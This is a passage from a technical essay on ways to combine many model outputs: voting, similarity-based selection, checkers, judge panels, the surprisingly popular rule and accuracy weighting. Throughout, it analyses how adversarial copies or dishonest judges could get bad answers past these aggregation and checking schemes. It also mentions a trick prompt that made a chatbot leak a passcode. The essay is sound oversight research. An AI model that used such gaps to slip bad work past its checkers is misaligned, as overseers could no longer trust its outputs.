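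She could instead return only what the plans in the winning group have in common, "move routine surgery to the spring". Like rounding 0.4471 to 0.45, this gives up precision for agreement. It protects her from a flaw in one copy's details, but the hospital still has to work out those details and could introduce a flaw in doing so.

### Asking a model for the most consistent answer

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) uses a language model to compare the answers. The user samples several responses, puts them all into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. The answers don't need a common format, because no program has to extract or match them. If the task is to list certain people or places, for example, the lists may all differ, but the model can select the one whose entries appear most often in the others. On mathematics problems,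 the method did about as well as an ordinary vote.

The model that selects the response needs to be good at comparing responses, and *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (2024) warns that this may take strong critical analysis. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) includes two examples which suggest that this skill might be missing when the responses are programs. The model compared answers to a school arithmetic problem step by step, but when given several programs, it chose one without working through them. Two examples can't show how common this is, but careful comparison would be especially useful for programs because exact matching fails on them.

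Another drawback is the extra computation needed for the model to reread all the responses in a new prompt. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) also mentions possible bias in the model that selects. It proposes instead that the model use a few specially trained tokens to produce a small numerical summary at the end of each response, and that these summaries be compared. This is faster, but two long plans that differ in one dangerous detail could have very similar summaries.

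The copy that selects a response can also fail. Suppose it goes wrong 1% of the time and then deliberately chooses a bad response if there is one. Among 20 responses with an error rate of 1%, there is an 18% chance that at least one is bad, so the selector's failures add about 0.18 percentage points to the error rate. With 500 responses, they add almost the full 1 point. The owner can reduce this risk by having many copies select from the same numbered list and counting their choices. Even if the good selectors were evenly divided among 20 responses, each response would get about 5% of the votes, and the 1% of bad selectors could not decide the result.

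Repeating the selection doesn't help when a bad response looks as consistent as the good ones, because good selectors will choose it too. It also doesn't remove shared errors, as *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out.

### Choosing the answer closest to the others

*Minimum Bayes risk* selection replaces the yes/no judgement of sameness with a degree of similarity. The user chooses a measure s that gives 1 for identical answers and 0 for completely different ones, such as the share of words that two translations have in common. Each answer then gets a score:

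score(y) = average of s(y, y′) over the other answers y′

and the user returns the answer with the highest score. The name comes from decision theory, where the Bayes risk of a choice is its expected loss. Here the loss is the dissimilarity between the chosen answer and another answer from the same source.

The rule covers several seemingly unrelated methods. If s is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, it is an ordinary plurality vote. If the answers are numbers and the loss is the distance between two answers, it selects a median.

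Minimum Bayes risk selection can prevent an empty translation from winning. Suppose 5% of copies return an empty text and the rest return different translations, any two of which have a similarity of 0.6. The empty text wins an exact vote because no other answer repeats. But it resembles only other empty texts, so its score is about 0.05, compared with about 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 for a real translation. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, the study that drew 1,000 translations of each sentence, also tested an approximate version of this rule and found it produced competitive translations.

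The rule favours typical answers, which is a disadvantage when there are several distinct kinds of good answer. Suppose the hospital's three kinds of plan again have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, and that two plans have a similarity of 0.8 if they are of the same kind and 0.1 if they are not. A surgery plan scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38. If one copy proposes doing a little of everything, and this plan has a similarity of 0.5 to all the others, it scores 0.5 and is chosen. It may be a sensible compromise, or it may carry out three measures too weakly for any of them to work.

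A repeated flawed essay that reads like a good one is harder to remove than an empty text. Suppose 1% of copies return the same flawed essay, every other essay is good and unique, and any two different essays, flawed or not, have a similarity of 0.6. In a large sample, a good essay scores 0.6 and the flawed one scores 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.604, so the flawed essay wins. If the mistake lowered its similarity to the good essays to 0.595, it would score just over 0.599 and lose. But real essays vary much more than this in how typical they are, so the difference would rarely decide the outcome. A measure based on shared words may not register the mistake at all.

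## Judging proposed answers instead of counting them

The owner can turn an open question into a yes/no question. She shows the copies one of the hospital's plans and asks each, "Is this plan bad?" Copies that would have written three different plans can still agree that this one leaves intensive care short of staff every weekend. The new question has one correct answer, so she can count votes on it.

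Suppose each copy judges the plan correctly with probability 1/2 + γ, independently of the others. As with randomised yes/no algorithms, a majority vote then brings the error down to δ with no more than

k = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

judges. If each judge is right 60% of the time, that is 231 judges for an error of 1%. No cleverer way of combining the votes helps much, since any rule needs a number of judges on the order of log(1/δ)/γ².

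In Christiano's 99-to-1 example, the owner could draw an answer, show it to 231 such judges, keep it if most of them call it good, and otherwise draw another. A bad answer passes at most 1% of the time and a good one at least 99% of the time, so at most about 0.01% of the answers she keeps are bad, which is a hundredth of the floor. The proof of the floor doesn't apply because the judges' replies depend on which answer is bad.

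The judges can be wrong about most bad plans, as long as they approve good plans more often than bad ones. Suppose they approve 90% of good plans and 70% of bad ones. A simple majority would let nearly every bad plan through, but an owner who knows the two rates can require 80% approval instead. The formula still holds, with γ as half the gap between the rates.

### Search problems with recognisable solutions

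Complexity theorists have defined a class of problems for which this method works. *In a World of P=BPP* (Goldreich, 2011) sets two conditions for the class. One efficient randomised algorithm must find a valid solution with probability at least 2/3 whenever one exists, and another must check whether any proposed solution is valid. Goldreich remarked that this definition allows error reduction, which may fail without the second condition.

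The procedure is to run the finder many times, check each result and return the first one that passes. Two runs of a prime-finding program almost never return the same prime, so voting fails, but a quick test can confirm either one. The procedure can work even if the finder usually fails. If the finder succeeds in only 1% of runs, 1,000 runs include at least one valid solution with probability 99.996%.

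He also gave a problem where good answers are plentiful but no program can recognise them. All deterministic programs are put in a numbered list. Given an input of n binary digits, the task is to return any string of n binary digits that differs from the outputs of the first n − 1 programs on that input. For n = 20, fewer than 20 of about a million strings are bad, so a random guess is almost always good. Yet no deterministic program can solve the task in general, because its own output counts as bad on any input with more digits than its position in the list. No program can check answers either, because a deterministic program could then solve the task by trying all the strings in order and returning the first that passed.

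Many real solutions are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so Goldreich's full definition allows a middle group that the checker may either accept or reject. Tell (2024), in *On defining PPT-search problems and PPT-optimization problems*, describes these solutions as "in limbo". He shows that a finder that returns a valid solution with fairly small probability can be turned into an algorithm that returns an invalid one only with exponentially small probability. But the new algorithm may return solutions in limbo, because the checker may accept them. Tell counts this as a shortcoming, since the original finder had to produce valid solutions and the new algorithm only has to avoid invalid ones.

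For the hospital, suppose 10% of plans are good, 60% are barely adequate and 30% are bad. A checker that rejects only the bad ones brings the error close to zero, but six out of seven of the plans it passes are barely adequate. Tell's alternative definition, which Goldreich also proposed, replaces the verdict with a quality score between 0 and 1. The algorithm must then return a solution whose score is close to the best possible.

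### What an imperfect checker lets through

Suppose 1% of answers are bad, and a checker accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the standard names for these two acceptance rates, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Out of 100,000 answers, 89,100 of the 99,000 good ones pass, and so do 100 of the 1,000 bad ones. Bad answers therefore make up 100 of the 89,200 accepted answers, or 0.11%. The owner must generate about 1.12 answers for each one she accepts.

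Each independent approval divides the odds of a bad answer by nine, the ratio of 90% to 10%. Of the answers that pass two checks, 0.012% are bad, and of those that pass three, 0.0014% are bad. If the source is poor, however, and 95% of its answers are bad to begin with, 68% of those that pass one check by the same checker are still bad.

These figures assume that each check has an independent chance of catching the mistake. Suppose instead that 5% of the bad answers, or 1 in 2,000 of all answers, contain a flaw that no check catches. The checker still accepts 10% of bad answers on average, so a single check gives the same result as before. The table shows the error when an answer has to pass every check.

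| Checks an answer must pass | Error if checks are independent | Error if 5% of bad answers always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.112% | 0.112% |
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.066% |
| 3 | 0.0014% | 0.069% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.145% |

The last column rises after two checks because each further check rejects 10% of the remaining good answers and none of the undetectable bad ones. A majority vote among many checks avoids this, since it accepts nearly all the good answers, but the error still can't fall below about 0.05%. This new floor depends on how many bad answers look good to the checker. Christiano's adversarial copies would try to produce such answers, and if all their answers passed as easily as good ones, the error would stay at 1%.

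### Repeated checking with regeneration

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) tests this with language models. One model writes a response and n checkers vote on it independently. If fewer than k approve, the model writes a new response and the checkers vote again. The method can work even when there are thousands of different good responses, as long as the checkers are more likely to approve a good response than a bad one.

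Let b be the share of responses that are bad, and let P_good and P_bad be the probabilities that a good and a bad response collect at least k approvals. Then

error = b·P_bad / (b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good)

average cost = (1 + n·c) / (b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good)

where the unit of cost is one unchecked response and c is the cost of one check.

In the first task, GPT-4o-mini had to find the positive value of p for which the two roots of x² + px + 12 differ by 1. After it answered, a scripted user insisted that the answer was 5, when it is 7, and the model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 trials. The checkers were copies of the same model that saw only the problem and the final answer. They approved 73% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. With six checkers, the model had to write 2,405 answers before 1,000 passed, and 15.6% of those 1,000 were wrong. Each accepted answer cost 6.6 times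 as much as an unchecked one.

In the second task, a customer-service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a passcode secret from a user who sent a trick prompt. It gave the passcode away in 11 of 50 unchecked responses (22%). Of the 1,000 responses accepted after checking, 3.2% gave it away. The improvement is a little smaller than a drop from 22%, because in the main run only 168 of the 1,137 responses (15%) were unsafe before checking.

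Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six, but their formula then predicts errors of 3.7% and 0.35%. Their published predictions, 15.5% and 2.2%, match the formula with three approvals and are much closer to the results. The experiments therefore probably used three, and a stricter threshold might have done better.

The algebra result is also weaker evidence about judging than the drop from 62% suggests. GPT-4o-mini almost always solved the problem correctly before the user objected, so the owner could have kept its first answer. The checkers had an advantage because they never saw the objection. Withholding the input that caused an error is still useful, because it can keep a judge from making the same error as the author.

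Watts and Sokol estimate from their measured approval rates that reaching an error rate of one in a trillion would take about 109 times the resources of an unchecked response on the first task and 160 times on the second. Samples of at most 100 responses are too small to support these estimates. A convincing bad response that turns up once in 1,000 runs would be missing from a sample of 100 about 90% of the time, and it alone could push the error rate far above one in a trillion. Their proof that the error rate keeps falling assumes that the response with the highest approval rate is good. If that response is bad, a strict enough threshold will select it. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the assumption holds when the number of possible responses is enormous.

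### More samples with the same checker

A reliable checker makes it worthwhile to generate many answers. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with automatic tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250.

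Without such tests, most of the gain can be out of reach. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used the samples that Brown and colleagues had released for MATH, a set of competition problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) reached 98%, but the accuracy of a majority vote stayed near 43%.

The difference is smaller for recent systems, but it hasn't gone away. Terminal-Bench V2 consists of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that pooling the attempts of every system on the public leaderboard, and picking a successful one whenever there was one, would score 98.9%. The paper's method, which uses a language model as the judge, scored 86.5%. The two scores may not come from the same pool of attempts, so the gap of about 12 points is only a rough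 measure of what better judging could add.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for how far sampling can go. Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts correct answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. A sample then passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the owner draws N samples and picks at random among those that pass, she gets a correct answer with probability

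(τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. For the poor source above, with 5% correct answers and the 90/10 checker, the probability of success is 25% with 10 samples and 31.8% with 30, and it cannot exceed 32.1%.

This limit mattered in 2024, when some researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying until its answer passed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger hidden set to decide which programs were really correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the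 hidden ones. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

The mistakes were ordinary. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because their lists contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list.

Stroebl and colleagues also scored each correct program as +1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computation were free. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. Easy tasks usually yield a correct program within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

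Iyengar's measurements are compatible with the finding about weaker models, although they seem to contradict it. On HumanEval, 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o passed the original tests, compared with 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a small early model. These are shares of wrong programs, whereas Stroebl and colleagues looked at shares of passing programs. If GPT-4o were wrong 10% of the time and Vicuna-7B 90% of the time, about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 12% of Vicuna-7B's. GPT-4o's share would be lower because it would make far fewer mistakes, even though its mistakes are harder to catch.

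A checker can also do harm by rejecting good work. In Iyengar's analysis, a software agent that made one attempt at each bug fixed 32.5% of them without a checker. Filtering its attempts through a language model lowered this to 25.1%, because the model rejected correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. A lenient threshold for accepting fixes worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

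### Asking more judges

Iyengar tested repeated judging with verdicts from eight language models. Each call went to one of the eight at random, and the final verdict was that of the majority of calls. On MATH-500, a single call accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A vote over nine calls accepted 95.5% of correct answers and 53.4% of wrong ones, so voting let through more wrong answers.

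If judges with these rates had erred independently, the owner could have required eight approvals out of nine and accepted 88% of correct answers and only 2% of wrong ones. But about a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges, compared with the 15% or so expected from independent errors. A stricter threshold removes only answers that some judges doubted, so it would have missed many wrong answers that raised hardly any doubts.

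A majority of k judges lowers the share of correct answers among those accepted, compared with one judge, exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

where F_k and T_k are the probabilities that the majority accepts a wrong and a correct answer. On MATH-500, nine calls multiplied the first probability by 1.052 and the second by 1.026. The final success rate barely moved, changing by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On the science questions of GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones by 7%. Success there rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. More judges help if a wrong answer tends to fool a minority of them, and the owner can only find out whether it does by testing the judges on questions with known answers.

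Kwok and colleagues got more information from a language model's ratings by averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, instead of taking the most likely score. Taking the most likely score often gives two attempts the same rating, which happened for 27% of pairs on Terminal-Bench. With 20 score levels, the averaged scores ranked the successful attempt above the failed one 77.5% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the coarsest setting.

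Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised this accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%. Fifteen independent judges who were each right 74.7% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote. The repeated evaluations must therefore have made mostly the same mistakes, and averaging removed only the small random part of the error.

### Weighting judges of unknown quality

Some judges are much better than others, but a vote counts them equally. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 language-model judges and reward models, which are models trained to score responses. Their success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting them using many answers already labelled right or wrong beat a plain average by up to 11.2 points. When only 1% of the data was labelled in this way, accuracy fell by about 20% on average.

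Their method, Weaver, estimates most of what it needs from how often the judges agree. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on good and bad answers alike, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement A satisfies

2A − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three judges there are three such equations. If judges 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, judges 1 and 3 agree 66%, and judges 2 and 3 agree 62%, the accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%. The only other solution is 10%, 20% and 30%, so the owner also has to know that the judges do better than chance.

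With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver averaged 87.7% on several sets of reasoning and mathematics problems, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. Weaver used fairly weak judges and very few labels, yet Saad-Falcon and colleagues report gains of 14.5 points over a single answer and 13.5 over a majority vote.

The method is weakened by its assumption that the judges are independent. When two judges tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy, and both get more weight than they deserve. Weaver's results may also not hold on other data. Iyengar tested Weaver's combined score on answers from an earlier Llama model. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing by the judges' verdicts. On a larger set of GPQA questions, it was right about 43% of the time, worse than the 46–49%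 from a single call to one judge.

### When judging is easier than answering

Judging is easiest when the answer includes something a program can fully verify. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, however hard the proof was to find. If it fails to confirm a correct proof within its time limit, one can generate another. Stroebl and colleagues contrast this with tests for programs, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. Most answers aren't formal proofs, though, and even many mathematical proofs aren't written in a form Lean can read.

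At the other extreme, a judge may have to redo the whole task. The obvious way to check that 17 times 24 is 408 is to multiply the numbers again, and a copy that makes a mistake when answering may make the same one when judging. The judges in Kim and colleagues' study similarly accepted mistakes that they shared.

Watts and Sokol expect their method to be most useful in engineering and design, where spotting a fault is often easier than producing a sound design. The same is true of parts of the hospital's plan. Writing a good plan means weighing surgery, staffing and vaccination together, but finding the weekend gap in intensive care only means comparing the rota with the number of beds. A judge who finds the gap can name the weekend, and anyone can then confirm it. Approval is harder to confirm, because someone would have to check for every fault the judge may have missed.

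Asking judges a separate question about each kind of fault could help them find those faults. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, a judge using any one of three criteria preferred the successful attempt 75.2% to 76.4% of the time, and combining all three raised this to 78.3%. This modest gain of two to three points was about the same as the gain from repeating the evaluation 16 times.

Other faults in the plan depend on things nobody knows yet. If the plan relies on 80% of staff accepting a vaccine, and only half will, a judge can't tell this from the text. The judge has to forecast the response, just as the author did, probably with the same knowledge. When judges approve such a plan equally often whether its forecast is right or wrong, their votes give no evidence about that fault, and the error floor remains.

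## Using what respondents expect others to answer

If most judges miss a flaw in the hospital's plan and only a few notice it, a majority vote approves the plan. Those few may also expect the others to miss the flaw, but an ordinary vote doesn't collect that expectation.

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a way to use what respondents expect others to answer. Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most of their respondents said yes, probably because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Most respondents also said, correctly, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. An owner who knows no American geography sees a majority for yes both times, and cannot tell from the majorities alone which one is wrong.

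### Votes and confidence are not enough

Weighting votes by respondents' stated confidence does not always correct a wrong majority. On the Philadelphia question it changed nothing, because people who said yes were about as confident as people who said no. Prelec and colleagues also proved that this weighting can fail even if every respondent reasons perfectly.

In their model, a question has two possible worlds, one where yes is correct and one where no is. Each respondent has private evidence, which works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on yes or no. The bias depends on which world is real. Everyone knows both biases and the initial probability of each world, but nobody knows which world is real. Respondents use Bayes' rule to combine this knowledge with their own toss, vote for the more likely answer and state its probability as their confidence. The table gives their figures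 for the two questions.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability that yes is correct | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if yes is correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if no is correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |

For example, a yes voter on Philadelphia has confidence

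(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

The votes and confidences are identical for both questions, but the correct answers differ. Any rule that uses only votes and confidences must return the same answer to both, so it gets one wrong. The 99-to-1 proof uses the same argument, with 100 situations that look alike instead of two.

The general theorem covers any number of possible answers. For any answer and any set of votes and confidences from ideal respondents, one can construct initial probabilities and coin biases that would produce exactly those reports if that answer were correct. The construction divides by the probability that respondents give to the chosen answer, so it fails if that probability is zero. If an ideal respondent is certain that an answer is wrong, the owner can rule it out. Otherwise, the owner still needs to know how people would have voted if a different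 answer had been correct.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The owner asks each respondent to answer a yes-or-no question and to predict what percentage of respondents will say yes. The owner then picks the answer whose share of the votes is higher than the average prediction for it. Prelec and colleagues call this the *surprisingly popular* answer.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, illustrate the rule with made-up figures for Philadelphia. Suppose 80% of respondents say yes and expect 95% to say yes. The other 20% know about Harrisburg, say no, and expect 80% to say yes. The average prediction is

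0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%

Respondents predicted that 8% would answer "no", but 20% did. The rule therefore picks "no", which is correct, even though 80% answered "yes".

In the ideal model, the rule works because each prediction is an average of the vote shares in the two worlds, weighted by how likely the respondent thinks each world is. A vote for an answer is evidence for it, so the correct answer gets more votes in the real world than it would in the other. Including the other world in the average therefore makes the prediction for the correct answer too low. With the figures in the table, the average prediction for yes is 81% on Philadelphia and 42% on Columbia. The actual share of yes votes is 67% on both, so the rule picks no for Philadelphia and yes for Columbia.

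The proof assumes an unlimited number of honest respondents whose private evidence is independent once the correct answer is fixed. They must know how the votes would split in each world, and at least some of them must vote for the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues argue that the rule still works if respondents consider only the world they think more likely when predicting votes. They also argue that respondents who find prediction too hard and say 50% only bring the result closer to an ordinary majority vote.

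With three or more options, several answers may get more votes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues therefore give a different formula, which also uses the votes that supporters of each answer predict for the other answers. It requires the supporters of an answer to give it a higher probability than anyone else does. This requirement fails if, for example, people who vote for A think it is 40% likely to be correct, while people who vote for B think A is 45% likely and B 55%. If A is correct, the formula then wrongly selects B.

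Predictions don't lower the floor in Christiano's 99-to-1 example. The copies behave the same way whichever answer is bad, so their predictions don't change either. The rule could help with the hospital's plan if the owner asks judges whether the plan is bad and some of them see the flaw but expect most others to miss it.

Because the rule lets a minority win, it also gives dishonest copies more power. Suppose 99% of judges are honest, correctly call a plan bad, and predict that 99% will do so. The other 1% call it good and predict that everyone will call it bad. The average prediction for "bad" is then 99.01%, just above the actual 99%, so the rule approves the bad plan. In a majority vote, the dishonest judges would need half the votes. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying respondents for honest answers and accurate predictions. This may work for people who want the money, but it's less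 clear that it would deter a copy trying to get the bad plan approved.

### Experiments with people

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 two-way decisions. Three groups of 32 to 51 people at MIT and Princeton judged 50 statements about state capitals, and 39 online workers judged 80 general-knowledge statements. Twenty-five dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant. Twenty art professionals and 20 graduate students judged whether each of 90 artworks was worth more than $30,000.

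Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but this difference could have been due to chance.

In the art study, majority voting magnified a reasonable assumption. Most artworks are cheap, so someone who doesn't recognise a piece will guess a low price. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 artwork above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Under the surprisingly popular rule, about 25% of the votes were enough to classify a piece as "expensive".

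The rule cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general-knowledge questions. On 81% of the general-knowledge questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, so the rule rarely overturned the majority.

Both sets of questions included many that mislead people. Every statement about capitals named the state's largest city, which in most states is not the capital. Prelec and colleagues also chose the general-knowledge questions so that majorities in earlier trials had been wrong on about half of them. A majority vote would normally make fewer errors, leaving less for the rule to correct. In their simulations with ideal respondents, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. The rule was almost always right in large groups, but with 30 respondents and 50 questions, only about 40% of simulated studies detected a significant advantage.

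### Estimating accuracy from agreement

An owner who has many questions can also learn from how often respondents agree. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often doctors make mistakes when nobody knows the correct assessments. In a simple version, the owner provisionally treats the majority answer to each question as correct and scores each respondent against those answers. She then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to respondents with high scores, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

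The rates of agreement between the previous section's three judges fit accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, but they also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. More data can't settle which set is right, because reversing every correct answer and replacing each accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of every pattern of replies unchanged. For example, if the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70% and the correct answer is yes, all three judges say yes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. The probability is the same if the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30% and the correct answer is no, since a judge who is 10% accurate then wrongly says yes 90% of the time, and likewise for the other two.

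The hypothesis that all respondents are mostly right therefore fits the data as well as the hypothesis that they are all mostly wrong. Starting from majority answers assumes that respondents generally do better than chance.

The assumption can hold on average and still fail on some questions. In the earlier 60/40 mixture, copies were right 64% of the time overall but only 40% on the harder questions. On those questions, the method would usually treat the wrong answer as correct and lower the scores of the copies that got it right.

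### Weighting models by their correlations

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, applied this idea to panels of language models. If a model chooses correctly among K options with probability x, and the models' errors are independent, the best possible rule gives its vote the weight

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

and returns the answer with the highest total. A model that guesses at random gets a weight of zero. If all the models are equally accurate, they all get the same weight and the best rule is an ordinary vote. The method therefore has nothing to offer an owner who runs identical copies of one system.

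In one simulation, four models were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on questions with two options. A majority vote was right 85.1% of the time, and a vote using the best weights was right 91.4% of the time. All of the gain came from the roughly 21% of questions on which the models split two against two. Majority voting picks at random on those questions, while the weighted vote picks the best model's answer. The weights don't change any other result, because the best model's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and the other three add up to 2.64, so those three models can still outvote it when they agree.

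The owner usually doesn't know these accuracies. Ai and colleagues estimated them by finding the values that best match how often the models agree, and excluded the reversed solution by assuming that no model does worse than random guessing. They tested panels of four models, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4, on three sets of questions. UltraFeedback asks which of two responses is better, and MMLU is a four-option exam. The third set, from the non-profit ARMMAN, asks which women will drop out of a telephone programme on maternal health.

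| Test | Majority vote | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over voting were small, but they were consistent across other panels and larger when the panel included weak models. Adding models didn't always help. A panel of eight, made up of these four and a weaker model from each family, scored lower than the four alone on all three tests.

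On the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, weighting the models' votes raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%. The correct answer can have at most two votes on these questions, so an ordinary vote can select it only by winning a tie. Much of the gain probably comes from breaking those ties in favour of better models.

Ai and colleagues also tested a version of the surprisingly popular rule and found it worse than majority voting. They explain this with an example of two models that are always right and two that guess. If both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two good models always agree, so each one's vote predicts the other's and their answer is unsurprising. The rule therefore picks the guessers' answer. Ai and colleagues' *inverse* rule computes each expectation as if the other models had answered differently, which favours the good models.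 In this example it is always right, while a majority vote is right 87.5% of the time and the original rule 75%.

This result doesn't contradict the human experiments. Prelec and colleagues asked people what others would say about Philadelphia in particular, while Ai and colleagues calculated expectations from agreement across all the questions. Those averages can't reflect the knowledge that most people will get this particular question wrong. The proof that the inverse rule does better also concerns the correct answer's average lead, and a larger average lead does not always mean more correct decisions.

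### Passing votes to similar reasoning

Repeated samples from one model have no separate track records to compare, but their reasoning differs. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, used these differences to adjust votes. They drew 128 samples per question from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer and keeps more of its vote the more its samples agree. It passes the rest to other groups according to how similar their reasoning is to its own, and those groups may pass it on again.

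On one philosophy question, ten groups reached a wrong answer by unrelated arguments, and six reached the correct one by similar arguments. Enough weight moved to the six that the correct answer won by 8.94 to 7.06.

Sakai and colleagues give an exact condition for such a reversal when all the groups on each side are alike. Let k groups support answer A and a smaller number m support B, out of n in total. If each group on a side keeps a share α of its vote, it passes on r = (1 − α)/α times as much as it keeps. Let λ be the part of the passed weight that goes to the other side. The minority wins when

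n(r_A·λ_A − r_B·λ_B) > k − m

The left side is about 5.4 for the philosophy question, more than the majority's lead of 4. The condition does not depend on which answer is correct. On an engineering question with seven groups on each side, the samples supporting the wrong answer were more consistent, and the wrong answer won.

Across 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, delegation raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. At least one group had the correct answer on 44.7% of the questions, so no method that chooses among the groups' answers could have gained more than four points. Some of the gain may again come from ties, because Sakai and colleagues counted every tied majority vote as wrong. They also compared delegation with a vote among the 16 groups rather than with a direct vote among all 128 samples.

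### Polling language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five ways of combining answers on questions whose answers have no convenient check. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Of the 335 yes/no questions, 100 each came from BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (whether an everyday scenario makes sense) and a new set about events after the models' training data ended. The other 35 came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

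The preprint reports drawing 25 samples per model for each question and type of prompt, at two randomness settings, and also pooling all five models for 125 votes per question. It gives a total of 375,000 responses, but the design it describes produces at most 335,000.

One prompt asked for an answer, another for an answer with a confidence rating, and a third for the percentage of language models that would say yes. The five rules for combining the answers were a majority vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by confidence, a vote weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. No rule was consistently better than a single sample. The table shows accuracy for the largest model at the higher randomness setting.

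| Rule | Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample, on average | 21.4% | 69.9% | 75.6% | 51.8% |
| Majority vote | 20.2% | 69.9% | 77.1% | 52.1% |
| Most confident answer | 14.6% | 68.7% | 72.9% | 55.2% |
| Weighted by confidence | 14.6% | 71.2% | 72.2% | 53.8% |
| Weighted by prediction | 22.8% | 66.9% | 69.0% | 48.9% |
| Surprisingly popular | 25.4% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 52.0% |

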